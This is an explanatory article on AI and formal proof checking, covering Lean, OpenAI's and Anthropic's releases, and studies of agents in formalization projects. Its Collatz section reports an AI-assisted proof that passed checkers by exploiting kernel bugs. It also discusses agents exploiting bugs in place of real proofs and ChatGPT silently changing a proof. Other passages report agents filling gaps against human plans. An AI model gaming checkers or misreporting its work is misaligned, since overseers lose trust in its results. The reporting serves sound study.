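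Small error rates add up over many definitions. Suppose that a theorem depends on 100 definitions and that each has a 0.1% chance of containing an unnoticed error. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one definition is wrong is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%. With 1,000 definitions, it would be about 63%. Real errors aren't independent and many would do no harm, so these invented figures are not an estimate for any actual project.

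### What the October Lean files prove

Buzzard counts 290 theorems with Lean code in OpenAI's October release. For about 38 of them, roughly one in eight, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said that it did. Buzzard's impression is that some formalizations were incomplete when OpenAI decided to publish, so it released what it had.

One of these papers presents a proof, in full generality, of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in the Lean file is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. Buzzard calls this an impressive achievement but not the headline result. A Mastodon user, theHigherGeometer (2026), believes the code for a document on the homotopy hypothesis, an idea from topology, falls short in the same way.

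None of this means that the theorems are false. The three papers that OpenAI withdrew because of a sign error had no Lean code, which is mild evidence in Lean's favour. Buzzard has no reason to think that the untested Lean files will fail.

People can also overstate their own results. The AI agents that write the website Artificial Wasteland asked Buzzard's questions about the 26 Lean files behind its pages. The site's *The Footprint Moved* reports that every file passed six kernels, but thirteen statements on the site claimed more than the files prove. The agents flagged twenty more statements for later. In most of those, the file proves something exact about its own definition, while the page's claim is about the real thing that the definition stands for.

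### Compiling the code and comparing the statements

Compiling a proof can take powerful hardware. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13 million lines of code on Fermat's Last Theorem, he put them in a sandbox, a closed-off part of his computer, because AI-generated code could in theory delete his files. His computer then ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he couldn't make any claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and the company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

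Lean also changes every month. Two of Artificial Wasteland's 26 files no longer compiled under the newest version, and only one of its 25 sets of instructions for checking them specified a Lean version. The Lean community therefore asks people to publish a whole project, which records the exact versions of Lean and its libraries, and to make sure the build includes the file with the main theorem.

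One also has to check whether the code proves what it seems to prove. The blue double check marks in the editor aren't enough, because they still appear when an earlier lemma has a gap. Listing the axioms the proof uses reveals such gaps and any axioms the author has added, but it doesn't reveal whether somebody has changed the meaning of the symbols in the statement.

For proofs from an untrusted source, The Lean Language Reference recommends a program called comparator. A person first writes a "challenge", a Lean file with the statement and gaps for the solver to fill. De Moura, in *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, gives a tiny example:

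```
def large : Nat := sorry
theorem large_lt : 37 < large := sorry
```

The solver has to supply a number and a proof that it is greater than 37, such as 38 and a one-line proof. Comparator builds the solution in a sandbox, exports the proof and checks it outside the sandbox. The theorem and every definition it uses must match the challenge exactly, except for the gaps left for the solver. The kernels must accept the proof, which can use only the permitted axioms. A solver who redefined "<" so that 37 < 5 would fail, because the statement would no longer match the challenge.

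Whoever writes the challenge has to be careful about the gaps left for the solver to fill. One of the 2024 Olympiad problems asks for all real numbers α with a certain property. If the challenge leaves the answer open, a solver could fill in "the set of all α with that property", leaving almost nothing to prove. Comparator would accept this, although an Olympiad judge would not.

Even at this level, users have to trust that Lean's logic is sound, that comparator and its sandbox work, and that no bug affects every kernel at once. They also have to trust that the challenge means what they think it means. Mathlib helps with this because its maintainers have already vetted its statements of some famous problems. For anything else, the Lean community wants an expert to confirm that the formal statement matches what the author claims.

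### Navier–Stokes: two proofs of one theorem

A formal statement can be right and its proof valid even if nobody has checked the accompanying paper. The dispute over OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result from September is mainly about this problem.

The theorem is that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. As *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) explains, most people mean the version without such a force when they talk about the Navier–Stokes problem, and OpenAI has said it won't claim the prize. Even here, a reader has to check closely what the theorem covers.

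About ten thousand agents found a proof in 88 hours, and the Lean version took another 17 hours. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) reports that the written proof is 166 pages long and that a second model formalized it. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that the Lean version is about 230,000 lines long.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, argue that the Lean proof is not a translation of the written one. They start with a toy example, a wrong proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* ≥ −1. The proof factors the polynomial as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² instead of (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). When they asked ChatGPT to turn the wrong proof into Lean, it used the correct factors without saying so, and Lean accepted the result.

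They then compare two estimates in OpenAI's paper with the closest Lean versions. The first is about functions on a torus, where both coordinates wrap around. Given a smooth function *F* whose average is zero, the goal is to find a function φ whose rate of change in a certain fixed direction is *F*. To control the first *m* derivatives of φ, the written proof uses the first *m* + 4 derivatives of *F*, but the Lean proof uses *m* + 5.

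The extra derivative comes from a small difference in method. Both proofs break *F* into waves. To get φ, you divide each wave by a number that can be as small as about 1/*r* for a wave of frequency *r*, which can make the wave larger by a factor of about *r*. Each derivative of *F* that you control reduces the estimate for that wave by a factor of *r*. With four derivatives, the waves in the estimate shrink like 1/*r*³. There are about *r* waves with frequency near *r*, so the total behaves like the sum of 1/*r*², which is finite. The Lean proof makes the waves shrink like 1/*r*⁴, which also gives a finite total but requires a fifth derivative, so its estimate is weaker.

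The other example involves a larger change. It concerns a bound on the effect of pressure near the edge of a large region, a step towards showing that two solutions must be the same. The written bound depends only on the size of the difference between the two velocities, while the Lean bound also depends on how quickly that difference varies in space. The proofs also differ. For one step, the written proof cites a theorem from the literature, but the Lean proof uses more elementary facts.

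Human formalizers do this too. The volunteers in the Liquid Tensor Experiment replaced a whole construction because the original needed too much unformalized background. But they knew about the change and disclosed it publicly, whereas OpenAI described its Lean files as formalizations of the results in its papers, which readers could easily take to mean that Lean had checked the papers.

Bastounis and colleagues accept the formal theorem. They say the written proof needs the same peer review as any other, but do not claim that it is wrong. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* cites them for a dispute over whether the formal *statement* matches the informal one, but the two mismatches Bastounis and colleagues describe are in intermediate estimates and in the arguments for those estimates.

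They blame the way people set up the task. An AI system gets a correct formal statement and a written proof as a guide, then revises its Lean code until Lean accepts it. Nothing in this loop rewards staying close to the written proof, and if that proof contains an error, the system can succeed only by departing from it. Translating the Lean proof back into English doesn't solve the problem, because someone then has to compare two written arguments and check the English translation as well.

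The paper also contains a theorem that resolving ambiguities in mathematical text is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the standard example of a problem that no program can solve. This is a worst-case result, and people and programs prove theorems every day even though provability is undecidable too. The concrete mismatches are better evidence, but there are only two. Bastounis and colleagues checked them by hand, which they describe as delicate and very time-consuming. They expect similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Euler equations but haven't examined it in detail.

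### The false refutation of the Collatz conjecture

Everything so far assumes that the kernel works. In July 2026 it didn't.

The Collatz conjecture is about what happens when you start with a positive whole number and repeat one step. If the number is even, you halve it, and if it's odd, you multiply it by 3 and add 1. Starting from 6, for example, you get 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture is that you always reach 1, whatever number you start with.

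On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean proof that the conjecture is false. The proof contained no `sorry` and passed both Lean's kernel and nanoda, an independent checker written in another programming language, but it did not establish that the conjecture is false. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean and leads its development, describes what happened in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026).

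The kernel had failed to check part of a complicated kind of definition, and the proof exploited this. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the proof to a short proof of "false", from which any statement follows, including the Collatz conjecture and 0 = 1. The developers had a fix ready an hour after Gopinathan reported the problem. Lean's normal front end catches the faulty definition before it reaches the kernel, so a proof can exploit the bug only by deliberately bypassing the front end.

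Nanoda had a different bug, which its developer had fixed a week before the report, but the copy that accepted the proof was out of date. The proof got past both checkers because the old nanoda wrongly allowed the part that Lean's kernel skipped. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

Two programs written separately are unlikely to have the same bug, so a second checker is good protection against accidents. It's weaker protection against somebody looking for holes, who can combine one in each program. The checkers may also be less independent than they seem. A third one, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its author had modelled that part on the kernel's code. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), comparator could also accept the proof if it was used without another checker.

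The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) describes another kernel bug, which the developers had fixed six days earlier. Patrick Hulin had found it with the help of a language model. That bug didn't affect comparator. After the Collatz incident, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI searched the kernel with an AI system specialized in cybersecurity and found several more mistakes. In 2008, Hales had counted only a handful per system in 15 to 20 years.

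According to Breitner, who works on Lean, people worried that an AI agent might find it easier to exploit a bug than to prove the theorem, because AI models had become very good at finding bugs and were also writing enormous proofs. He calls this concern theoretical because he has yet to see an agent try it without explicit instructions.

### Paulson's criticism

Two days after Gopinathan's report, Paulson argued that the incident was a symptom of Lean's design. Lean stores complete proofs so that other programs can recheck them, while Isabelle and the other descendants of Milner's LCF discard them. Paulson compares stored proofs to a spare car that you tow everywhere in case of a breakdown. In this incident, the kernel failed and rechecking the stored proof didn't catch the error. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel had missed.

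Paulson also thinks that Lean's kernel does too much. In Isabelle and HOL, people construct recursive functions and complicated data types from a few basic axioms. He compares this tedious work to breaking rocks, but mistakes in the construction can't make the system inconsistent because the kernel still checks every step. In Lean, the rules for such types are part of the kernel. He admits that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, and recommends HOL Light or HOL4 to anyone who cares most about soundness.

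De Moura's account, which appeared two days later, answers part of the criticism without mentioning Paulson. He argues that independent checking still works, since the false proof needed two unrelated bugs, and that users just have to keep both programs up to date. Nanoda caught all the further bugs that Selsam found. This is close to the evidence Paulson had said was missing, although people found these bugs by looking for them, and nobody had published a false theorem that depended on one.

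De Moura also defends stored proofs on security grounds. Lean users can write programs that build proofs, and an attacker's program could tamper with the computer's memory while the kernel is running. If the proof is stored in a file, users can check it elsewhere, out of reach of the attacker's code. This matters a lot more for proofs from an untrusted AI agent than for proofs from the colleagues Milner had in mind.

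Paulson's complaint about the size of the kernel has held up better. Lean's developers have since started to simplify its logic, partly to make checkers easier to write. Paulson also wondered why systems like Lean couldn't build their data types from something more basic. In August, Breitner released a tool that constructs every kind of Lean data type from five simple ones and proves that the results obey the expected rules. He needed it for his experiments with checkers, but it shows that much of the "honest toil" Paulson asks for is possible in Lean too.

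### A kernel with a consistency proof

After his experiments, Breitner wanted a stronger safeguard, a checker that could never accept a proof of a false statement, whatever tricks the proof contained. His first attempt justified each of its steps in a small system of set theory as it went. It could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib but was too slow for practical use.

The next checker, con-leche, comes with a single proof that covers everything it will ever accept. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, reports that Claude wrote both the checker and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that every statement con-leche accepts can be interpreted as a true statement about sets. Since 0 = 1 is false under that interpretation, con-leche can't accept a proof of it. Con-leche is also fast, checking all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds.

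The proof assumes that set theory is consistent, which few mathematicians will object to. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, cites a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner, who showed how to translate between set theory and a logic of the kind Lean uses. In one direction, the translation needs extra axioms about very large sets.

Con-leche is somewhat circular because Lean's official kernel checked its consistency proof. This would be a problem only if the proof depended on a bug in that kernel, and other checkers can check the proof too. De Moura is more concerned about bugs in the compiler that turns con-leche into a working program. Breitner therefore had AI translate con-leche into Rust, a different programming language, and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. A false proof would now have to get past two compilers that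 are unlikely to share a bug.

Since October, Lean users have been able to run all of these checkers with one command. De Moura warned that the current method doesn't scale to projects like the 13-million-line one on Fermat's Last Theorem, and one repository already has more than 50 million lines. None of the checkers would detect the zeros in Buzzard's example, because even a perfect kernel only checks that a proof establishes the statement as written.

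### Finding the lines that matter

A person has to read the statement, but software can find the definitions it depends on. Yanahama and Sannai's Lean Atlas displays a project as a graph of definitions and theorems. When you select a theorem, the tool follows everything in its statement, then everything in those definitions, and so on. It ignores anything used only in a proof, such as the factorials in Euclid's theorem, since the kernel checks proofs.

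If everything that remains is correct, and Lean's standard library and Mathlib are too, then the theorem says what people intend. Yanahama and Sannai tested the tool on six projects:

| Project | Average reduction in items to read | Example: items before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Prime number theorem | 99% | 309 → 1 |
| Carleson's theorem on Fourier series | 96% | 1,963 → 5 |
| Brownian motion | 94% | 227 → 14 |
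| Physics library | 69% | 196 → 94 |
| Imperial College's Fermat project | 60% | 25 → 16 |
| Security of a digital signature scheme | 27% | 45 → 22 |

The reduction is large when a project consists mostly of proofs and small when it consists mostly of definitions. However, a smaller percentage reduction doesn't necessarily leave more to read. The example from the signature project leaves 22 items, while one theorem in the Carleson project leaves 105 after an 88% reduction.

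The figures count items, not reading time, which can vary enormously. They also leave out everything in Mathlib, so the prime number theorem counts as a single item only because other people have already vetted the definitions it uses. For the classification of finite simple groups, Buzzard's 5,600 crucial lines are only about 2% of the 250,000 that the file imports, but they include the definitions of sporadic groups, which, as far as he knew, nobody had carefully checked.

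## Two studies of who chooses the next step

An agent may already have chosen the lemmas, the order of the work and which parts of the project to leave alone before anyone reads the statement of the finished theorem. Two groups of researchers have studied these choices. Collins, Frieder and colleagues (2026), in *Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows*, asked people how much they wanted to hand over to AI and watched others formalize proofs with it. Gyevnár and DeDeo (2026), in *Autonomous AI Agents Systematically Diverge From Human Preferences in Proof Formalization*, let agents decide what to work on in real projects and compared their choices with people's.

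### What people say they want

The survey ran in October and November 2025. Forty people replied, and Collins and colleagues kept the 31 who had some formalization experience and wrote substantial answers. Of these, 27 gave a usable answer about how they wanted to divide the work with AI. Eighteen of them (66.7%) wanted to keep high-level creative or strategic control, and four more never wanted to use AI. Nineteen wanted AI to automate core parts of formalization, but only 11 mentioned using it to discover proofs.

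One respondent wanted help with lemma names and boilerplate, but wrote that the "why" of a proof "should still come from me". Another wanted to write the theorem statements with a few words about each proof, such as which lemmas to use in an induction, and then move on while an agent filled in the rest. This second approach is close to how people already work with Sledgehammer.

These percentages are rough. People answered in their own words, and the researchers sorted the answers into categories, sometimes guessing what a respondent meant. Someone who cared about control but didn't mention it wouldn't be counted as caring about it.

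A larger and newer survey suggests that many people still feel this way but may not get to act on it. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) reports answers collected from 268 graduate students and postdocs in September and early October 2026. One suspected that AI could solve their entire research problems but preferred to guide the proofs and let AI fill in details. Another would have preferred never to use AI in mathematics but felt pressure to keep up with people who did. Several professors had sent a third respondent AI-generated proofs to check, which made them feel demoted from collaborator to "machine checker". These are individual comments, and the respondents disagreed about a lot. One was relaxed about AI taking over because they "just wanted to know" the answers.

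*The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) counts 1,225 papers that disclose AI involvement in constructing a proof, but the count does not show who chose the strategy.

### Seven people and six problems

The user study took place between May and August 2025, before the survey. Seven people who knew at least some Lean received six problems with written solutions and had to formalize both the statements and the proofs. They did three problems in a week without AI and three in a week with any AI tools they liked. Collins and colleagues chose the order at random and asked the participants to record their screens.

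One problem was to find all whole numbers *x* for which 12*x* leaves remainder 9 when divided by 15. Dividing everything by 3 shows that 4*x* must leave remainder 3 when divided by 5, so the solutions are the numbers 5*n* + 2. A full proof has to show that every solution has this form and that every number of this form is a solution. One participant proved only the first half, correctly, and the graders marked the answer wrong.

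With AI tools, the probability of a correct formalization rose by 30 percentage points (95% interval 10 to 50), after allowing for differences between people and between problems. Nobody solved the geometry problem, which depends on a point whose existence is obvious on paper but takes a careful continuity argument to prove in Lean.

The tools had no statistically significant effect on time. The estimated time was about 7 minutes longer with AI, but the interval runs from 44 minutes shorter to 57 minutes longer. With only 41 timed attempts, the study could easily have missed a large effect.

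The participants used AI in very different ways:

- Five wrote most of the Lean themselves and used AI to complete lines or find lemmas. The recordings show people stopping to read suggestions and often rejecting them.
- One used nine tools for different jobs. On the remainder problem, this person had AI write a formal statement, suggest tactics and generate whole proofs, then deleted most of the result and wrote a much simpler proof almost unaided.
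- One left most of the work to AI. On the same problem, this person spent about an hour pasting code from chatbots into Lean and pasting the error messages back. In one five-minute stretch, they prompted GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, eight times and accepted seven of its suggestions outright.

The participant who delegated most solved only one of the six problems, the remainder problem. They took about three times the average time and left a comment apologizing for how ugly the proof was. They had little experience with Lean or mathematics, so we can't tell how much delegating contributed to these results.

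The result also may not hold today. The tools of mid-2025 often produced nonexistent tactics or confidently worded wrong answers, and coding agents that run Lean and fix their own errors were not yet widely used. Someone who gave these six problems to a current agent would probably do much better, even without understanding Lean any better.

That also makes the other participants' control hard to interpret. They may have checked every suggestion because they wanted to direct the proof, or because so many suggestions were wrong. In the survey, 73.3% of those who sometimes or always used AI complained that it was unreliable. The participants also started with written proofs, so somebody else had already chosen most of the strategy. The study therefore shows how a few people supervised the details of a formalization, but not whether they would keep control of the strategy once AI could supply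 it.

### Replaying nine projects

Gyevnár and DeDeo call their method simulated collaboration. They took nine public Lean projects, including those on the Freiman–Ruzsa theorem and sphere packing, and Imperial College's project on Fermat's Last Theorem. Each project has a history of commits, which are saved sets of changes. The researchers used every commit that changed Lean code, except those that only merged separate lines of work. For each one, they restored the project to its state just before the commit and removed access to everything later.

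They then gave an AI agent the project and its topic, and asked it to "take the next step". The agent could read the earlier history and had no time limit. They compared its changes with what the person had done, then moved on to the next commit in the human history without carrying over the agent's changes.

They did this with Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, each in its company's coding tool (OpenAI's is called Codex). The table counts declarations, Lean's general term for definitions, lemmas and theorems:

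| | People | Claude | Gemini | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added | 10,618 | 4,640 | 1,974 | 2,056 |
| Modified | 6,975 | 6,178 | 4,876 | 1,394 |
| Removed | 4,913 | 408 | 618 | 57 |
| Share of modifications that were to declarations with a `sorry` | 19% | 92% | 80% | 59% |
| Median size of a modification, in characters | 20 | 150 | 84 | 103 |
| Share of edits with no link to another edit in the same commit | 38% | 77% | 69% | 82% |

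The agents mostly looked for a gap and put a block of proof in it. They were much less likely to modify something even one or two steps away from a `sorry`, while people's modifications were most often two steps away. For example, a person stuck on a gap might restate a nearby lemma to make the gap easier to fill. The agents were still selective, and even Claude modified only about a tenth of the declarations with gaps.

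People removed far more than the agents did, but some of that was tidying up, because the count treats renaming a lemma or moving it to another file as one removal and one addition. Even so, the agents seem to have treated existing code as something to complete rather than reorganize.

The agents also tended to work near the top or bottom of a proof, while people were more willing to work in the middle. In Euclid's proof, the definition of a prime is at the bottom, the theorem is at the top, and the lemmas about factorials and prime factors are in between. In a large project, the middle is a dense network of lemmas that use one another. Gyevnár and DeDeo suggest that declarations near the top and bottom are easier because they resemble code the models have seen before. But the intermediate lemmas are largely what makes a formal proof match one human argument instead of another, so mathematicians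 might most want to know what an agent is doing there.

This finding is less certain than the one about `sorry`. A program can find a `sorry` by searching the text, but to find the middle of a proof it must work out which declarations depend on which. Compiling every version would have taken too long, so the researchers used a simpler program. A comparison with Lean on the final versions showed that it missed about 39% of the dependencies. Many of these never appear by name in the code, but in several projects the program also poorly estimated how far a lemma is from the main theorems.

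The researchers used another language model to measure how predictable each piece of Lean was. The agents avoided unusual statements but favoured unusual proofs, which they made more predictable. Most of this increase in predictability came from filling gaps. For proofs without a `sorry`, the increase was much smaller but still present for all three agents, whereas people left the predictability of such proofs almost unchanged.

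### Why a gap may be there on purpose

Suppose you are formalizing Euclid's theorem and write the lemma "every number greater than 2 has a prime factor", with `sorry` in place of a proof. An agent proves it. While working on the main theorem, you notice that *n*! + 1 is 2 when *n* is 1, so the lemma must also cover 2. You change the statement, and the agent's proof may no longer work.

Here the `sorry` let you test the lemma first. People also use `sorry` in Lean when they know the statement is false as written, expect somebody else to supply the result, or haven't decided how the argument should go.

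Gyevnár and DeDeo found that people later changed the statements of between 25% (Codex) and 48% (Claude) of the gaps the agents had chosen to fill. The researchers take this as good evidence that much of the filling was premature.

This would be better evidence if the study also reported, for comparison, how often people changed the statements of gaps that the agents had ignored or that people had chosen to fill. Statements in an unfinished project change often, so the agents may have chosen no worse than at random. Some changes may also have been so small that the old proof would need only a quick repair.

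Some gaps are left for others to fill. Buzzard (2025), in *accelerating FLT (with tactics or AI)*, wrote that he had learned in the first months of his Fermat project to "state more sorries, and set more tasks", because this brought other people in. An agent that filled one of those gaps would be doing what he wanted. But the code alone often won't show which gaps are ready, and people may have settled this elsewhere. The sphere packing team, for instance, coordinated its volunteers through social media and weekly video meetings, which the agents in the replay couldn't see.

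### How much depends on the instructions

Gyevnár and DeDeo kept the request "Take the next step" vague so that it would suit any project, and because they expect such open requests to become more common. Filling a gap is a reasonable response, since a formalization isn't finished while it contains a `sorry`, and they didn't ask for restructuring or better lemmas.

Agents behave differently under other instructions. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) describes a system that doesn't use the number of gaps to measure quality. It counts a faithful statement with a `sorry` as progress, and undoes a finished proof if its statement is unfaithful. In *LeanMarathon*, the developers gave agents written guidance on restructuring proofs, and one agent then replaced a broad automatic search with direct arguments and moved the shared parts into separate lemmas. The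 Fermat agents were guided by their graph of statements. The replay therefore shows how three agents behaved by default and doesn't establish a limit on what agents can do.

The analysis is also correlational. The agents may have responded to the word `sorry` itself or to something else about the declarations that contained it. Testing this would have required adding or removing gaps, which would have made the projects unnatural. The models' training data may have included later versions of these public projects. Newer models might also choose differently. Some of the "human" commits may contain AI-written code, which would make the true differences larger than the measured ones.

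### When someone else finishes the project

Nobody lost control in the replay, since the agents worked on copies of old versions. The sphere packing project shows how people can lose control in practice. In *Mathematicians in the Age of AI*, Avigad (2026) recounts that the team welcomed AI in late 2025 and revised AI-generated contributions before adding them. Math, Inc. contributed openly in November, but then stopped communicating and worked on finishing the proof in secret. Hariharan, who had started the project with Viazovska, looked pale when he came to Avigad's office after finding out.

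A finished proof had never been the team's main aim, and they worried that Math, Inc. would declare the project done and leave nobody with a reason to improve the code. The company then agreed to share the credit and help with the revision, but the cleanup was now a different job. Hariharan and colleagues report that Gauss had added many small definitions without the supporting lemmas that would make them easy to reuse, and had often repeated the same pattern instead of turning it into a lemma.

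In this case a company took the decision away from the team, and an agent with better judgement about gaps would not have prevented that. Loss of autonomy was also one of the risks in the Leiden Declaration. Better tools can help with the more ordinary problem of an agent that follows its own plan when its user still wants to be in charge.

### Lea

*Lea* (Patel, Arturi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed for this purpose. Mathematicians can edit the proof, refuse an action, rewrite part of the blueprint or suggest a different strategy while an agent is running. They can also start from a paper and mark the theorems they want to formalize. Lea labels a result "verified" when it passes a strict mechanical check, but only a person can label it "audited". Lea removes the "audited" label if anyone changes the theorem or the project files it depends on.

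A run can also end with a disproof. In one example, an author asks Lea to prove that if *d* divides *n*, then *d* ≤ *n*. The agent finds a counterexample with *n* = 0, which every number divides, and the author decides to add the condition that *n* is at least 1.

Patel and colleagues tested Lea on a theorem about partitions, which are ways to write a number as a sum of positive whole numbers when the order doesn't matter. You can draw the partition 4 + 3 + 1 as rows of 4, 3 and 1 dots. The largest square that fits in the top left corner, the Durfee square, is 2 by 2. Three dots remain to its right and one below. If *p*(*n*) is the number of partitions of *n*, sorting all partitions by the side *s* of this square gives

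*p*(0) + *p*(1)*X* + *p*(2)*X*² + … = the sum over *s* of *X*^(*s*²) / ((1 − *X*)(1 − *X*²)…(1 − *X*^*s*))²

The square accounts for *X*^(*s*²), and the dots to the right and below account for one factor each in the denominator.

A mathematician outlined this argument in a few chat messages, and Lea produced a complete Lean proof. The mathematician sent 28 messages, mostly to approve a definition or approach that Lea had proposed. Only one had to correct a serious mistake. Near the end, Lea proposed a final theorem stating that the partition numbers equal the counts you get by sorting partitions by their squares. This is true, and Lean would have accepted a proof of it, but it isn't the formula above, which the mathematician had already given.

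This is a single case, reported by the system's developers without a controlled comparison with other tools. The mathematician mostly exercised control by approving Lea's proposals, partly because they deliberately gave little guidance to see what Lea would decide. Approving a good proposal takes much less work than coming up with one, but it's easy to do without thinking. Lea records whether a person or the agent made each change, so researchers could study how often people step in and whether doing so improves the result.

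## Proofs about software, from seL4 to Claude

People also use proof assistants to prove what programs do. Tactics, gaps and the proof checker work as they do in mathematics, but the theorem is harder to find. Mathematicians had agreed on the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem long before anyone formalized it. Most programs have no agreed statement of what they should do, so somebody has to write a specification first.

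### A sorting program that returns nothing

Suppose you want to prove that a program `sort` puts lists of numbers in order. An obvious specification is that no number in the output comes before a smaller one:

`∀ xs, Sorted (sort xs)`

A program that ignores its input and always returns the empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no numbers in the wrong order. The specification leaves out that the output must contain the input's elements. Even if you add that the same numbers must appear in both, the program can still turn 2, 1, 2 into 1, 2. You have to count how often each number appears:

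`∀ xs v, count v (sort xs) = count v xs`

Together, the two lines determine the output for every list of numbers. They aren't enough for a list of people sorted by surname, because two people called Smith can come out in either order, and someone who had already sorted the list by first name may want to keep that order. Neither line limits the running time. A program that tries every ordering until it finds a sorted one satisfies both, but 20 different numbers have about 2.4 × 10^18 orderings.

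Larger programs require more decisions about what to prove. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives the example of a queue that several parts of a program use at once. Before a prover can start, a person or another program must decide whether the queue only has to avoid corrupting memory or must also release items in the order they arrived, and whether it can run out of memory.

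### Twenty person-years for seL4

seL4 is a very small operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines of C. An operating-system kernel is the part that controls the hardware, and is unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant. seL4 shares out memory, passes messages between programs and controls what each program may access. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a proof in Isabelle that the C code meets its specification for every input.

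The proof connects three descriptions of the system:

- The abstract specification describes what each operation does but not how. The scheduler, for example, may pick any task that is ready to run.
- The executable specification adds data structures and algorithms. Here the scheduler looks for a ready task by priority, starting with the highest. The team generated this description from a prototype in the programming language Haskell.
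- The C code adds details such as how the data sits in memory.

Each description must refine the one above it, meaning it never does anything the higher one rules out. For example, picking the ready task with the highest priority refines picking any ready task. One proof shows that the second description refines the first, and another shows that the third refines the second, so together they show that the C code refines the abstract specification.

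Much of the work went into invariants, which are properties that hold before and after every operation. Two invariants of seL4 are that no two objects overlap in memory and that every reference points to an object of the right type. Deleting an object would break the second invariant if something still referred to it, so the team had to prove that no such references remain after a deletion. Choosing an invariant is part of the strategy, like choosing a lemma. It has to be strong enough to help with the rest of the proof but weak enough that every operation preserves it.

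For seL4, people chose the invariants and wrote the proof scripts, while Isabelle's tactics filled in small steps. The proof took by far the most work of any part of the project. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts it at 200,000 lines and 20 person-years. Klein and colleagues attribute about nine of those years to tools and libraries. Writing the abstract specification took only about four person-months, although the team kept correcting it as the proof exposed mistakes.

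The 2009 proof assumed that the C compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and a few hundred lines of assembly were correct.

### Claude proves that programs don't crash

By the spring of 2026, language models were doing much of the routine work in such proofs. Ilya Sergey, a computer scientist, verified the borrow checker of Move, a language for blockchain programs. A borrow checker rejects code that could misuse references to memory. According to slides from Lean (2026), the formalization has 39,000 lines. Claude repaired broken proofs and handled the routine cases, but a person still had to devise new proof strategies.

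In October, Anthropic and its partner Theorem published a much larger project, in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026).

The properties came from fuzz tests, small programs that feed arbitrary data to a library to see whether it crashes. All the libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for running such tests, so people had already decided which functions to call and what to check. But a fuzz test can try only some inputs. Trying all 2^64 inputs of just eight bytes, at a million per second, would take almost 600,000 years.

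EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes theorems showing that, for any input under 64 MB, the test program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check the programmer wrote into the code). Claude wrote the proofs in a few weeks, and Rocq's kernel checked them. Claude also had to find any invariants, since they were part of the proofs.

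The proofs are too long for anyone to read. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) gives a total of about 180 million lines, with roughly 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, mentions a billion lines.

According to OpenNET, Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One was in libexpat, a library that reads XML files, where certain inputs could overflow a block of memory. Nobody can prove that a program with a bug like this never crashes, so Claude sometimes had to patch the code first. The theorem then applies only to the patched code, not to the version people may still be running. Anthropic published the proofs for the programs that needed no changes.

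The theorems also cover only test programs that run in a single thread with a fixed amount of memory, on a model of Linux and a RISC-V processor. They don't cover every way that another program might call the library. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, quotes the project's caveat that "most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM", which are different kinds of processor. Most people also use a different version of the standard C library, and load it when the program starts instead of building it into the program.

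Most of the new theorems are much weaker than seL4's, so comparing these few weeks with its 20 person-years is misleading. An image library that turns every picture black never crashes, so it could satisfy such a theorem, like the sorting program that returns nothing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes such mistakes as conflicts with the implicit rules for how software should work, and notes that they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

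Two smaller parts of the project came closer to the kind of theorem that Klein's team proved. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format follows the published standard. It also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and a proof that the interpreter behaves as Python should. Because Python has no official formal specification, the researchers also ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and the standard one. The results matched for 99.95% of the programs, and OpenNET attributes the around 850 mismatches to known edge cases.

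### Taking lemmas from a language model

Some companies can't send their code to a language model because the code is confidential or the model is too expensive. Fang, Sun and Xiong (2025), in *Proof Strategy Extraction from LLMs for Enhancing Symbolic Provers*, use a language model once, in advance, to strengthen an ordinary hammer. Their tool, Strat2Rocq, prompts the model to prove existing Rocq theorems in plain English. The model then turns the steps into general lemmas and proves those in Rocq. CoqHammer can then use the lemmas on a personal computer without the model.

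In one example, an operation works like multiplication, except that the order of the elements may matter. Powers are defined by *x*^0 = 1 and *x*^(*n* + 1) = *x* · *x*^*n*. CoqHammer can't prove the theorem *x* · *x*^*n* = *x*^*n* · *x*, because it can't do induction.

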